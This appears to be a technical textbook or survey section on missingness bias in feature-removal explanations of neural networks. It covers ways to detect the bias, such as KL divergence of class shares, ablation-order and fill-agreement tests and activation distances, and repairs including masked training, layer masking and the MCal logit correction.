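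The result concerns exact guarantees in the worst case, so it doesn't rule out the methods of Aas, Frye and Taufiq and their colleagues, which estimate averages and accept some error. It also changes less for neural networks, because several of these explanations are already NP-hard to compute for them without a detector. The simple models that people choose because they are easy to explain are affected most. Amir and colleagues show that if a decision tree can serve as the detector for a tree classifier, a single tree can both classify and detect. Under the usual assumption that NP-hard problems have no fast solution, a single linear classifier can't do both, even when a second linear model would be a good enough detector.

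## Checking whether masking has disturbed the network

Any way of filling the gaps can produce inputs on which a network behaves oddly, so researchers should test the network on masked inputs before they interpret any scores. They can do this in four steps:

1. Mask random parts of many inputs, and compare how often the network predicts each class before and after.
2. Remove regions that should not matter, and count how many predictions change.
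3. Compute the same explanation with several fills, and measure how well the results agree.
4. Measure how far the masked inputs lie from the training data in the network's internal representation.

Much of this procedure goes back to *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* by Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022). They gave the name *missingness bias* to errors caused by the removal rule itself rather than by the loss of information. They compared two networks of similar size, both trained to sort ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes. ResNet-50 is a convolutional network, which slides small filters across the image and needs a value at every pixel. ViT-S is a vision transformer, which processes the image as a set of patches. Jain and colleagues divided each photograph into 196 patches of 16 × 16 pixels. To remove a patch, they painted it black for ResNet-50 and left it out of the set for ViT-S.

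In one test, black squares replaced patches of a flatworm photograph. The patches were random in one version, the most important ones in another, and the least important ones in a third. ResNet-50 mislabelled all three versions, as a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle and a cliff dwelling. ViT-S labelled two of them "flatworm" and one "sea slug". A photograph with black squares scattered over it looks a little like a crossword, so ResNet-50 seems to have classified the mask instead of what remained of the picture.

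### Comparing class frequencies

A bias of this kind shows up when we count predictions over many inputs. Let q_c be the share of clean inputs that the network assigns to class c, and p_c the share of masked inputs. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, measure the difference with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

missingness bias = Σ p_c × ln(p_c / q_c), summed over all classes

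The result is zero if masking leaves every share unchanged, and it grows as the shares move apart. Suppose a network labels half of the clean brain scans "tumour" and half "healthy", but labels 90% of the masked scans "healthy". The bias is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.529 − 0.161, or about 0.37 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. The order of the two distributions matters, since swapping p and q gives 0.51 for the same scans.

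Jain and colleagues used a closely related measure, the entropy of the predicted classes, −Σ p_c × ln p_c. Entropy is highest when the network predicts all classes equally often. If the clean shares are equal across m classes, the KL divergence is ln m minus the entropy of the masked predictions. In the brain-scan example, this is 0.69 − 0.33, which again gives 0.37 when rounded only at the end.

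When Jain and colleagues blacked out half of each photograph at random, ResNet-50's predictions were concentrated in a few unrelated classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton, while those of ViT-S stayed spread almost evenly over the classes. The ResNet result was similar when they filled the removed patches with the average colour, one random colour per image, or a random colour for every pixel. Blurring reduced the bias, but it also removes less of the image.

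Sridhar and colleagues found a shift like the one in our example when they blacked out patches of the input to a vision transformer trained to detect brain tumours. Its predictions moved towards "healthy", even when they avoided masking the central patches, where a tumour was most likely to be. In one scan, the label changed although the tumour was still in full view. The bias also depends strongly on how much of the input is missing, so measuring it only at 50% is not enough. Sridhar and colleagues tested images with between none and 15 of every 16 patches removed.

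Protecting the likely tumour area from masking is an important control, because a shift in predicted labels doesn't always indicate a fault. Suppose 60% of scans show a tumour and we mask every scan completely. An ideal network would give each one a 60% probability of "tumour", so its most likely label would always be "tumour". The label shares would move from 60/40 to 100/0, and the formula would give a bias of 0.51 nats even though the network was working correctly.

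Averaging the predicted probabilities instead of counting labels avoids this problem. The ideal network's average is 60% before and after masking. Exact conditional removal also preserves the average for any mask chosen without looking at the input, because averaging v(S) over all inputs gives the network's average output on clean data. A shift in average probabilities is therefore better evidence of missingness bias than a shift in label counts.

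Class frequencies can also stay the same while individual predictions go wrong. If masking changes the prediction from "tumour" to "healthy" for a tenth of the scans and from "healthy" to "tumour" for another tenth, the formula gives exactly zero. With 1,000 classes and a few thousand images, chance alone produces some divergence, so the result should be compared with the divergence between two separate samples of clean images.

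### Removing regions that should not matter

Counting changed predictions reveals errors that cancel out in the class frequencies. If a region has nothing to do with the class, removing it should seldom change the predicted label. Jain and colleagues removed patches in three orders: random, most important first, and least important first. ResNet-50's predictions changed rapidly even when the least important patches were removed first, while most of ViT-S's predictions stayed the same after large parts of the image were removed.

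A changed prediction can still be reasonable. "Sea slug" is a fair guess for a half-hidden flatworm, but "jigsaw puzzle" is not. Jain and colleagues measured this by calculating how closely each new label was related to the original in WordNet, a database that arranges words in a hierarchy of meanings. Once a quarter of the image was black, ResNet-50's new labels were largely unrelated to the picture. When ViT-S changed its answer, the new class was usually still related to the original.

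Comparing the orders in which regions are removed can also help show whether masking has disturbed the network. If predictions fail because information is missing, removing the most important regions first should lower accuracy the most. Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022), in *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested this on ResNet-50 with square patches and with irregular segments that follow the edges in the picture. The table shows the network's accuracy averaged over all masked fractions of the image, from none to all.

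| Order of removal | Patches, black | Patches, grey | Segments, black | Segments, grey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.181 | 0.240 | 0.395 | 0.463 |
| Most important first | 0.340 | 0.374 | 0.124 | 0.137 |
| Least important first | 0.582 | 0.621 | 0.767 | 0.787 |

The segments behave as expected, but with square patches, removing random ones did more damage than removing the most important ones, which is hard to explain by lost information. Balasubramanian and Feizi point out that scattered squares resemble a maze or a crossword, while the most important patches usually form a single block. Anyone who removes square patches can run the same comparison. If random removal does the most damage, that is a clear warning that the masking itself has disturbed the network.

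It is hard to know which regions are unimportant. Jain and colleagues ranked the patches for both networks with a saliency map from ResNet-50, which shows how sensitive the output is to each pixel. This is practical but somewhat circular, since the check is supposed to establish whether we can trust such explanations. They also ran a version that relies on human labels, in which they removed the people from 21,634 photographs and checked whether each network still recognized the other objects. ViT-S's predictions changed less often than ResNet-50's. Even here some changes are legitimate, because a person swinging an arm is evidence that a blurry object in the photograph is a tennis racket.

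### When a prediction survives masking

An unchanged prediction doesn't prove that the network is behaving sensibly. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) searched for the smallest sets of pixels that were enough for a confident prediction. They used backward selection, masking one pixel at a time and always choosing the one whose loss reduced the network's confidence least. On the ten-class CIFAR-10 photographs, networks often remained at least 99% confident with less than 5% of the 1,024 pixels left, even though these looked like scattered dots to a person.

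The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 for three convolutional networks. For the last two rows, Carter and colleagues trained new networks on images with 95% of their pixels already removed.

| Trained on | Tested on | ResNet20 | ResNet18 | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full images | Full images | 92.5% | 95.2% | 93.7% |
| Full images | Selected 5% of pixels | 92.5% | 94.8% | 93.3% |
| Full images | Random 5% of pixels | 10.0% | 10.1% | 10.0% |
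| Selected 5% | Selected 5% | 92.5% | 95.0% | 92.6% |
| Random 5% | Random 5% | 50.3% | 51.3% | 53.7% |

The original networks were slightly more confident on the selected pixels than on the full photographs. Four people who tried to classify the same kind of image were right only 19.2% of the time. On ImageNet, the Inception v3 network needed 9% of the pixels on average to be 90% confident, and many of those pixels were near the border. In a picture of a pizza, these pixels were mostly on the rim of the plate and the table.

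Carter and colleagues call this *overinterpretation*. They argue that the selected pixels contain real statistical patterns, because new networks trained on them did about as well as networks trained on full images. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the selection used the first network's prediction for the full image, so the pixels' positions can reveal the class. A new network could learn to recognize those positions even if the pixels' colours carried little information about the class.

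The random pixels don't have this problem, and they make it possible to separate the two reasons why an output can fall. When ResNet20 received only a random 5% of the pixels, its accuracy dropped from 92.5% to 10%, which is no better than guessing among ten classes. A network trained on such images reached 50.3%, so at least 40 points of the drop came from the first network's inability to handle these inputs, not from missing information.

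The selected pixels were also specific to one network. One ResNet18 classified them with 94.8% accuracy, but a second ResNet18, which differed only in its training run, reached only 25.8%. Carter and colleagues take this as a sign that the data contain many different patterns a network might learn. We would also expect this result if the search had found inputs to which one network responds oddly. Backward selection tries a huge number of masks and keeps those with the highest output, so it can find rare failures that random masks would miss. Methods that search for a mask, such as FIDO, therefore need checking on the masks they return as well as on random ones.

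### Repeating the explanation with other fills

Class labels are a coarse measure, and we ultimately want to trust the explanation. Jain and colleagues computed LIME explanations for each photograph with eight fill colours, made by setting red, green and blue each to zero or the maximum. For each of the 28 pairs of colours, they compared the highest-scoring patches using the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of patches in both sets divided by the number in either. Two random choices of 20 patches from 196 share about two patches, so their similarity is about 0.05.

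When the removed parts of an image were filled with different colors, ResNet-50's explanations agreed with each other hardly more than random ones did. Someone who asks why a network recognized a dog doesn't care whether the fill is red or cyan, so this disagreement is a fault in the explanations. With some other fills, there is good reason for the scores to differ, as with zero and average permeability in Stiller and colleagues' porous-ground problem.

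ViT-S's explanations agreed perfectly across the colours only because it never received any colour in the removed patches, so their agreement is not evidence that the scores are right. Agreement can mislead for pixel fills too, because all eight colours use the same square patches. If the network responds to the pattern of squares, every colour may produce the same error, so the shape of the masked regions is also worth varying. Repeating one colour with new random masks shows how much of the disagreement between colours is sampling noise.

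Jain and colleagues then asked whether the explanations described the networks at all. They removed the highest-scoring patches and counted how many predictions survived, a procedure known as the top-k ablation test. They did this with four rankings:

- LIME scores for the network itself;
- LIME scores for a second network of the same design, trained from a different random start;
- LIME scores for the other design, so ViT-S's scores for ResNet-50 and the reverse;
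- a random order.

ResNet-50's predictions changed at about the same rate under all four orders of removing patches. Removing random patches changed them as quickly as removing the patches that LIME had marked as important, or those chosen by another explanation method that learns a mask for each image. ViT-S's predictions changed fastest when patches were removed in the order given by its own explanations, followed by the order given by its twin's. ResNet-50's explanations and the random order had little effect on ViT-S.

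LIME's scores for ResNet-50 may still have been informative, because the test also used black patches, which changed the predictions enough to hide any difference between a good ranking and a bad one. A random ranking is therefore an essential control. If it does as well as the real explanation, either the explanation or the test has failed, and we can't tell which from the result.

*On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* (2024) acknowledges that missingness bias varies from case to case and is hard to measure, but suggests that a wider range of test cases makes it more neutral. That would help if the errors point in different directions, but if masking shifts most predictions towards "crossword puzzle", adding photographs only gives a more precise estimate of a biased result.

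### Newer networks

Jain and colleagues varied their training images only by random cropping and mirroring. Many later training recipes also cover parts of the images with grey, so that the network learns to cope with hidden objects. Balasubramanian and Feizi found that a ResNet-50 trained this way lost far less accuracy when they greyed out patches. By the checks described so far, its missingness bias is much smaller.

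But such a network can still use the shape of the mask. If we hide a pair of sunglasses behind a patch cut to their outline, the patch still looks like sunglasses. To test this, Balasubramanian and Feizi first covered each object with a patch of its own shape. They then cut the mask into quarters and moved each quarter to the opposite corner. The rearranged mask covers the same area but no longer has a meaningful outline, and parts of the object come back into view, so accuracy should rise.

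For the ordinary ResNet-50, accuracy rose only slightly as more of the object became visible for sunglasses and obelisks, which have distinctive outlines. For some classes, such as T-shirts, accuracy could even fall. The network did better with the whole shirt hidden behind a shirt-shaped patch than with parts of the shirt visible. The ResNet-50 with modern training still showed signs of using the outline for classes such as sunglasses and megaliths. In an explanation, using the outline would make the network seem to rely on the background, because it still predicts the label when the object is hidden.

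The colour of the patch can cause the opposite mistake. With black patches, the ordinary ResNet-50 often labelled a prairie grouse "black grouse", and it mistook a bee-eater, another bird, for a kite or a vulture. Because the black patch had shifted the prediction away from the right class, the background would seem to matter less than it does.

Masking can disturb vision transformers too. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) shows masked photographs that ResNet-50 gets wrong and vision transformers get right, but in those runs the transformers received no masked patches. The transformer in the brain-scan study received black patches. Jain and colleagues also found that black patches disturb ViT-S more than missing patches do, though less than they disturb ResNet-50. So a vision transformer still needs checking if the explanation tool paints over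 its patches, as standard tools usually do.

Sridhar and colleagues, who also propose a correction for the bias, found it outside image recognition too. It appeared in the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct when some words in medical exam questions were replaced by a placeholder, and in XGBoost, a decision-tree method for tables, when missing entries were set to the mean. All their datasets were medical, so the size of the bias may differ in other fields.

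### Measuring distance inside the network

Ren and colleagues warn that a masked input's appearance is a poor guide to how much it disturbs the network, which is a reason to run these tests. The two versions of ResNet-50 support the warning. The same grey patches disturbed one badly and the other only a little, because the two had been trained differently. Balasubramanian and Feizi also cite earlier work in which vision transformers kept up to 60% accuracy on ImageNet with 80% of each picture blacked out.

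Researchers should measure how unusual a masked input is in the network's *activations*, the numbers it computes between input and output. This requires three groups of inputs: a sample of training examples, clean examples kept out of training, and masked versions of those clean examples. The distance from the training group to the clean group shows how much ordinary inputs vary. Only the masked group's distance beyond that is a possible sign that masking has disturbed the network.

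The distance from a masked input's activations to those of the nearest training examples is a more informative check than the distance to those of its own clean version. If we remove the dog from a photograph of a dog on a lawn, the activations should change a lot, perhaps to values typical of empty lawns. The change is a concern if the new activations are far from those of any real photograph.

A similar problem arises when researchers alter activations directly to find out what they encode. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, tested three common techniques by measuring the earth mover's distance between altered and natural activations. This distance is the least total movement needed to turn one cloud of points into another. For all three techniques, it was greater than the baseline distance between natural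 activations.

Unnatural activations are hard to avoid when combining parts of natural ones. Suppose all natural activations lie within a distance of 1 from the origin. If we take the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1), we get (1, 1), which is about 1.41 from the origin and therefore outside the natural range. Marginal removal can produce unnatural inputs in the same way when it combines values from two rows of a table.

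Grant and colleagues separate harmless departures from harmful ones. If the next layer only adds two activations, changing them from (3, 3) to (4, 2) has no effect on anything that follows, even if (4, 2) never occurs naturally. A departure is harmful when it activates a part of the network that natural inputs leave inactive. In one example, a small network outputs class A when the sum of three units is positive. The third unit is zero for every natural input. Altering an activation from class B sets that unit to 0.5 and leaves the others at zero, so the network outputs A. This seems to show how the network recognizes A, but the result depends on a unit that no natural example of A activates.

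Distance alone can't distinguish harmless departures from harmful ones, because a large departure may be harmless and a small one may activate a hidden route. It should therefore be used alongside the tests of the output. Distance does have some predictive value. In a simulated task, Grant and colleagues fitted a method for altering activations on one set of classes and applied it to another. Differences in distance accounted for 73% of the variation in how often the altered network gave the expected answer.

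A departure can also have no effect in the situations researchers test but change the output in others. Grant and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the distance and repeating the experiment in different contexts. For masked inputs, that means running the checks on the kinds of input, mask shapes and amounts of masking that the explanation will use. A model built to behave differently on masked inputs could still pass these checks and mislead an audit that relies on masking.

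## Adapting the network so that it can handle missing inputs

If masking disturbs a network, filling the masked parts with something else may not solve the problem. Researchers can instead train the network on masked inputs, make its layers skip the missing parts, correct its outputs afterwards, or build a new network designed to handle missing inputs. All of these can make masked outputs more sensible, but some produce a different network from the one we wanted to explain.

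### Training on masked copies

Hase and colleagues call their version *Counterfactual Training*. It changes how a text classifier learns from each batch of examples:

1. Copy every example in the batch, along with its correct label.
2. For each copy, choose at random whether to keep 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the tokens (words or pieces of words).
3. Pick that share of tokens at random and remove the rest, using the removal rule that the explanations will use.
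4. Train on the originals and the copies together.

The masks are random because real explanations would be too slow to compute during training. One explanation can take hundreds or thousands of runs of the network.

Training on the masked copies lowered accuracy only slightly. Hase and colleagues compared BERT models trained with and without them on six datasets, always testing the models on complete inputs.

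| Dataset | Task | Standard training | Counterfactual Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | does one sentence follow from another? | 85.8% | 85.1% |
| BoolQ | yes/no questions about a passage | 74.2% | 73.8% |
| FEVER | checking claims against a text | 89.7% | 89.7% |
| Evidence Inference | results of clinical trials | 58.8% | 57.4% |
| SST-2 | sentiment of film reviews | 92.9% | 92.4% |
| MultiRC | reading comprehension | 69.0% | 67.8% |

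Accuracy fell by 0.7 points on average. The 95% intervals overlap on every dataset, so no single dataset is enough to establish a drop, but accuracy fell on five of the six.

The gain on masked inputs was much larger. Hase and colleagues randomly removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens from SNLI examples, and Counterfactual Training improved robustness by up to 22.9 points. It also eliminated almost all the differences between the ways of removing tokens.

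The masked copies keep the original label even when the mask hides the evidence for it. If a negative review contains "not good" and the mask hides "not", the network is trained on "good" with the label "negative". Most other reviews that contain "good" are positive, so the network learns how often each label goes with the words that remain. Ideally, it then gives the same output for a masked input as a separate network trained only on those words. Training on masked copies therefore replaces arbitrary outputs with learned ones, but it commits the researcher to one answer to the "what if" question. It doesn't show what the original network does when its input slots are overwritten.

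The training also changes how much removal appears to matter. On BoolQ, Hase and colleagues searched at random for the tokens whose removal lowered the network's confidence most. Removing the best sets they found lowered confidence by an average of 55.8 points in standard models and 31.6 points in counterfactually trained ones. They conclude that unfamiliar inputs make it easier to find sets of tokens that push confidence to an extreme. But training on masked copies may also have helped the network use the remaining words better, which would also reduce the drop.

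Jain and colleagues tried the same approach on photographs, retraining ResNet-50 and ViT-S on images with half of the patches removed. For each network, they used the same removal rule as in their other tests. Training took about 20 hours on four GPUs. The retrained ResNet-50 kept its predictions until many more patches had been removed. Its LIME explanations also became distinguishable from random ones, because removing the patches they ranked highest now changed predictions faster than removing random patches.

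Retraining hardly changed ViT-S, which suggests that it already handled missing patches well. The ResNet-50 was retrained and tested on black squares, so the result doesn't show how it would handle other colours or shapes. Balasubramanian and Feizi warn that retraining may be infeasible when the masks vary a lot in shape. As described in the previous section, a ResNet-50 trained with grey patches still made some use of the mask's outline.

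### Skipping the missing parts in a transformer

A network can also skip missing inputs without any retraining. This is easiest in a transformer, because its layers accept a variable number of tokens. Jain and colleagues drop patches from an image as follows:

1. Cut the image into 196 patches and turn each into a token, which is a list of numbers that includes a code for the patch's position.
2. Delete the tokens for the missing patches. The others keep their position codes, so a patch from the top left still counts as top left.
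3. Pass the smaller set of tokens through the remaining layers as usual.

*Attention masking* has the same effect but leaves the tokens in place. An attention layer updates each token using a weighted average of information from all the tokens. Attention masking sets the weights of missing tokens to zero and rescales the others so that they still add up to 1. For example, if three tokens have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the first is missing, the other two get 0.6 and 0.4. The mask has to apply in every layer, or information from a missing token could reach the output through other tokens.

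For text, attention masking differs slightly from deleting words, because deleting a word moves every later word one position earlier and masking does not.

Both techniques need access to the inside of the network, but they don't change its weights, and if nothing is missing, the output is unchanged. They can't follow the edges of an object precisely because a transformer can only drop whole patches. When a mask covered part of a patch, Jain and colleagues dropped all of it, so the network lost slightly more of the image than intended. Dropping also doesn't work for explanation methods that fade a patch gradually, since a token is either present or absent.

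An image with 40 tokens is still unusual for a network that always received 196 in training. Retraining ViT-S had little effect, which is good evidence that the missing tokens do little harm on ImageNet, but this may not hold elsewhere. Sridhar and colleagues added attention masking to vision transformers for medical images and found that correcting the outputs, as described below, often left less bias than masking did.

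### Layer masking for convolutional networks

A convolutional network can't drop patches, because its filters slide over a complete grid. Balasubramanian and Feizi get close to the same effect with *layer masking*. They carry a second grid through the network, which marks each position as present (1) or missing (0). At each layer that uses a filter, the method does the following:

1. Set the missing positions to zero.
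2. Fill the missing positions next to the visible area with the average of their visible neighbours. Repeat this inwards until the filled border is at least as wide as the filter.
3. Apply the layer's filter to the result.
4. Update the grid of ones and zeros. An output position counts as present if its filter covered at least one present position.

In symbols, a layer g with a filter of width k becomes

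g_m(x, m) = ( g(Pad_k(x, m)), MaxPool_k(m) )

where m is the grid, Pad_k carries out steps 1 and 2, and MaxPool_k carries out step 4. Near the end, the original network averages each of its internal maps over all positions. Layer masking averages over the present positions only, so that the zeros don't drag the result down.

The padding in step 2 prevents false edges. Suppose a missing pixel lies between two pixels with values 4 and 8. If we fill the gap with zero, an edge-detecting filter finds a fall of 4 followed by a rise of 8. Padding fills the gap with 6, which leaves only two rises of 2.

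This step accounts for much of the benefit. Averaged over several kinds of mask and all masked fractions, ResNet-50's accuracy was 0.44 with grey patches, 0.45 with layer masking and zero padding, and 0.56 with the full method. The full method's padding values are still invented, although they are based on what is visible and renewed at every layer. Balasubramanian and Feizi are therefore slightly too generous when they describe layer masking as running the network only on the visible part of the image.

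With layer masking, ResNet-50 was still over 70% accurate on ImageNet after a random half of each image's patches had been removed. Removing the most important patches first also did more damage than removing random ones, as one would expect, whereas with black or grey squares it had done less. Average accuracy with layer masking was 0.48 when the most important patches were removed first, 0.58 when the order was random, and 0.70 when the least important were removed first.

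The outline of the mask also mattered less with layer masking. Balasubramanian and Feizi repeated their test with object-shaped masks and rearranged versions of the same masks. Layer masking gave lower average accuracy than black or grey when the object was fully hidden, and higher average accuracy when the rearranged mask left parts of it visible. We would expect this if the network used the visible picture more and the outline less. However, the grid of ones and zeros still contains the outline, so the outline could still affect the result.

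Step 1 erases the hidden pixels before any other step, so they have no influence on the output. If nothing is missing, each step leaves the original calculation unchanged. Layer masking therefore satisfies both conditions that Covert and colleagues set for a removal rule.

### Correcting the outputs with MCal

Sridhar and colleagues propose a much cheaper repair called *MCal*, which leaves the whole network as it is and corrects only its *logits*, the raw scores that a classifier converts into probabilities. If z is the list of logits for a masked input, MCal replaces it with

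R(z) = Wz + b

where W is a table of weights and b is a list of constants, one for each class. With the four classes in the brain-scan data (three kinds of tumour and no tumour), W and b contain only 20 numbers.

To find these numbers, MCal runs the network on many clean inputs and on masked copies of them. It then minimizes

L(W, b) = average of −ln p_c, where p = softmax( W f(x′) + b )

Here x is a clean input, x′ is its masked copy, and c is the class that the network predicted for x. Softmax turns logits into probabilities. The loss is low when the corrected output for x′ gives c a high probability. MCal doesn't use the true label, so it needs no labelled data.

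This loss is *convex* in W and b, so every local minimum is a global minimum. We can write −ln p_c as the logarithm of a sum of exponentials of the corrected logits, minus the corrected logit for class c. The logarithm of a sum of exponentials is convex, and subtracting a linear term keeps it convex. The corrected logits are linear in W and b because f(x′) is fixed, and this also preserves convexity. Retraining the whole network has no such guarantee, because the logits depend nonlinearly on its weights.

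Sridhar and colleagues slightly overstate the result when they conclude from this that training will always reach the same solution. Adding the same number to every constant in b changes no probability, so many solutions are equally good. The guarantee also applies to the loss, not to the missingness bias itself, which is computed by counting predicted labels and so has no useful gradient.

In the brain-tumour example, masking pushed predictions towards "healthy" even when the tumour was still visible. MCal learns this tendency from many pairs of clean and masked scans and shifts probability back to the tumour classes. After this correction, LIME tended to assign less importance to patches near the border of the scan, where tumours are less likely to be.

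The size of the error depends on how much of the input is missing, so Sridhar and colleagues recommend fitting a separate W and b for each masking rate. Fitting each pair took at most five seconds in their tests of different training-set sizes. For the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, W and b would contain 1,001,000 numbers and could easily overfit. Restricting W to one weight per class reduces the total to 2,000.

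### How MCal compares with retraining

Sridhar and colleagues compared the repairs on eight medical datasets, using the KL measure of missingness bias. They report that MCal was often better than both fine-tuning on masked inputs and changing the network's architecture. It also outperformed temperature scaling, a common correction that divides all the logits by one number. Temperature scaling never changes which class has the highest logit, so it can't change the KL measure, which counts predicted labels.

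Retraining was still the best method for the brain scans. The table shows the bias that remained after fine-tuning on inputs with each feature masked half the time.

| Dataset | Model | Bias after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Brain scans | vision transformer | 0.0007 |
| Chest X-rays | vision transformer | 0.0267 |
| Breast tissue images | vision transformer | 0.0219 |
| MedQA exam questions | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.170 |
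| MedMCQA exam questions | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.152 |
| PhysioNet patient records | XGBoost | 0.0056 |
| Breast cancer measurements | XGBoost | 0.0057 |
| Fetal heart monitoring | XGBoost | 0.0066 |

Retraining succeeded with the image and tabular models but left far more bias in the language model, so it doesn't work equally well on every kind of network.

The comparison also gave MCal an advantage, because MCal used a separate correction for each masking rate while retraining produced one network for all of them. When Sridhar and colleagues fitted a single correction for all rates, MCal typically did worse than retraining. Even with separate corrections, MCal did worse than retraining in some of their longer runs on tabular data.

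### Does MCal restore the lost evidence?

Sridhar and colleagues take MCal's success as a sign that missingness bias is often a "superficial artifact" of the outputs. If so, the network would still recognize the visible tumour, and only its final scores would be skewed. MCal can correct those scores only if the masked logits still reflect the difference between scans.

Suppose a network outputs a single score for each scan, where a positive score means "tumour". Masking might affect two scans in either of these ways:

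| | Clean score | Masked score, if all scores shift | Masked score, if all scores become equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scan with a visible tumour | 2 | −1 | −4 |
| Scan of a healthy brain | −2 | −5 | −4 |

If masking lowers every score by 3, adding 3 to each masked score restores both predictions, because the masked scores still contain the evidence. If the masked scores are equal, no correction can separate the two scans, because MCal receives the same number for both. The best it can do then is output the overall share of each class. If the network predicted "tumour" for 60% of the clean scans, MCal would give every masked scan a 60% probability of a tumour.

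MCal uses the network's scores on the masked input to estimate which class the network would probably have predicted on the clean one. It doesn't restore evidence that the network has lost, or simply pull each output towards its own clean prediction. The class shares are a sensible answer when the mask covers everything, but when the tumour is still in view, they hide the fact that the network has failed.

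Missingness bias can be low in any of these cases, because the class shares can match even when individual predictions are wrong. Accuracy is more informative. Sridhar and colleagues found that calibration improved accuracy at every masking rate, so the masked logits probably still contained some evidence. But accuracy can also rise when a network stops predicting a rare class too often, so it should be compared with the accuracy of always predicting the most common class.

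A more direct test would be to mask the tumour in one copy of a scan and a healthy region of the same size in another. If MCal has recovered real evidence, the corrected probability of a tumour should fall for the first copy and stay high for the second.

The correction can affect explanations less than it affects predictions. Suppose it only adds a constant to each logit, with a different constant for each masking rate. A given logit then changes by the same amount for every coalition of the same size. If we compute Shapley values from that logit, they all change by the same amount too, so the ranking of the features stays the same. The ranking can change if we use probabilities instead, or if W mixes the logits of different classes.

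Because MCal needs only logits, it works on some models that outsiders can't retrain. Sridhar and colleagues applied it to selected exam questions answered by GPT-4o-mini, OpenAI's smaller commercial model. In one question about the side effects of cancer drugs, the word "hematuria" (blood in the urine) became more important after the correction. This symptom is typical of one of the drugs, so the new explanation looks more sensible, but they caution that it still needs expert review and further tests.

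### Training for missing inputs from the start

Developers of a new network can include missing inputs in its normal training. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters from Guide Labs. It is a *masked diffusion* model, a type that learns by restoring text that has been partly masked. Training uses a noise level t between 0 and 1, replaces each token with a mask symbol with probability t, and teaches the network to predict the original tokens at the masked positions.

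The model therefore learns a meaning for the mask symbol, which Madsen and colleagues describe as "no information at this position". Its output for masked inputs depends partly on the training data, unlike in the sentiment example from Hase and colleagues. The ideal prediction for a hidden token is its probability given the visible tokens, so running such a model on masked inputs approximates conditional removal.

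The range of masks used in training matters as well. If t is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, the chance of hiding one particular set of k tokens out of n is

∫₀¹ tᵏ (1 − t)ⁿ⁻ᵏ dt = 1 / [ (n + 1) × C(n, k) ]

where C(n, k) is the number of sets of that size. Every number of hidden tokens is then equally likely, from none to all, which suits the Shapley formula's equal weighting of coalition sizes. Counterfactual Training covers a narrower range, because its masked copies never keep more than half of the tokens.

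Madsen and colleagues argue that explanations of ordinary models are unreliable because nobody trained those models to support them. They instead build the conditions an explanation must meet into the data, architecture and training objective. For feature removal, this means the model should be trained on inputs with features removed in the same way as in the explanation. They say that masked training makes removal in-distribution "by construction".

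That claim is convincing for tokens hidden at random, but less so for other masks. Random masking almost never hides one whole paragraph and leaves everything around it intact. Steerling-8B also generates text in blocks and treats earlier blocks as finished text, so masks in those blocks should be checked separately.

Madsen and colleagues trained Steerling-8B on about 1.35 trillion tokens. They report that its average benchmark score is within roughly 10% of the scores of open models of similar size, which used 2 to 16 times as much compute. This comparison covers the whole design, which also includes a layer of human-readable concepts, so it doesn't measure the effect of masked training alone.

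Built-in support for missing values is not enough to prevent missingness bias if training never used it. XGBoost accepts tables with blank entries because each branching point in its decision trees has a default direction for missing values. Sridhar and colleagues found that using this feature led to more missingness bias than filling the gaps with the mean on the breast cancer and fetal heart data. A likely reason is that training tables with few or no gaps provide little information for choosing the default directions.

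### When missing data has a meaning of its own

A clinical network might combine a scan, blood tests and a doctor's notes, but many patients will lack at least one of these *modalities*, or kinds of data. Developers can prepare the network for these gaps by training it on incomplete records and by hiding whole modalities at random during training. A researcher can then remove the scan from a patient's record without giving the network a kind of input it wasn't trained on.

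But doctors order scans for patients they are worried about, so scans are not missing at random, and a missing scan can itself be evidence of good health. Suppose 500 patients had a scan and 30% of them have the disease, while 500 had no scan and 5% of them have it. If the network has no other information about the patients, it learns to associate a missing scan with a risk of 5%. When we remove the scan of a patient who had one, the predicted risk falls towards 5%, even if the picture showed nothing of interest. The explanation then attributes this drop to the picture, although it comes from the doctor's decision to order the scan.

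Hiding scans at random during training reduces this effect but doesn't remove it. If the developers hide half of the 500 scans, 750 patients have an empty slot. Of these, 100 have the disease: 25 who never had a scan and 75 whose scan was hidden. The risk for an empty slot is therefore about 13%, but the right figure for someone whose scan exists but is hidden is 30%. Using two different symbols, one for "never done" and one for "hidden", lets the network learn both risks. The explanation should then use the symbol that matches the question it is meant to answer.

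### Explaining the original network

The main objection to these repairs is that we may end up explaining a different network from the one we meant to explain. Jain et al. and Balasubramanian and Feizi both raise this objection to retraining, but it applies much more to some repairs than to others.

| Repair | What it requires | What it changes | Output when nothing is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
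| Training on masked copies | training data and computing time | the network's weights | can change |
| Token dropping, attention masking | access to a transformer's layers | how the network runs | identical |
| Layer masking | access to a convolutional network's layers | how the network runs | identical |
| MCal | logits for clean and masked inputs | the outputs | identical only if we switch the correction off |
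| Training for gaps from the start | a new network | everything | no earlier network to compare |

The simplest way to meet this objection is to deploy the adapted network, so that the explanations describe the network that makes the decisions. For the text classifiers of Hase and colleagues, this would lower accuracy by less than a point on average. It doesn't help explain decisions that the old network has already made, or a network that belongs to someone else.

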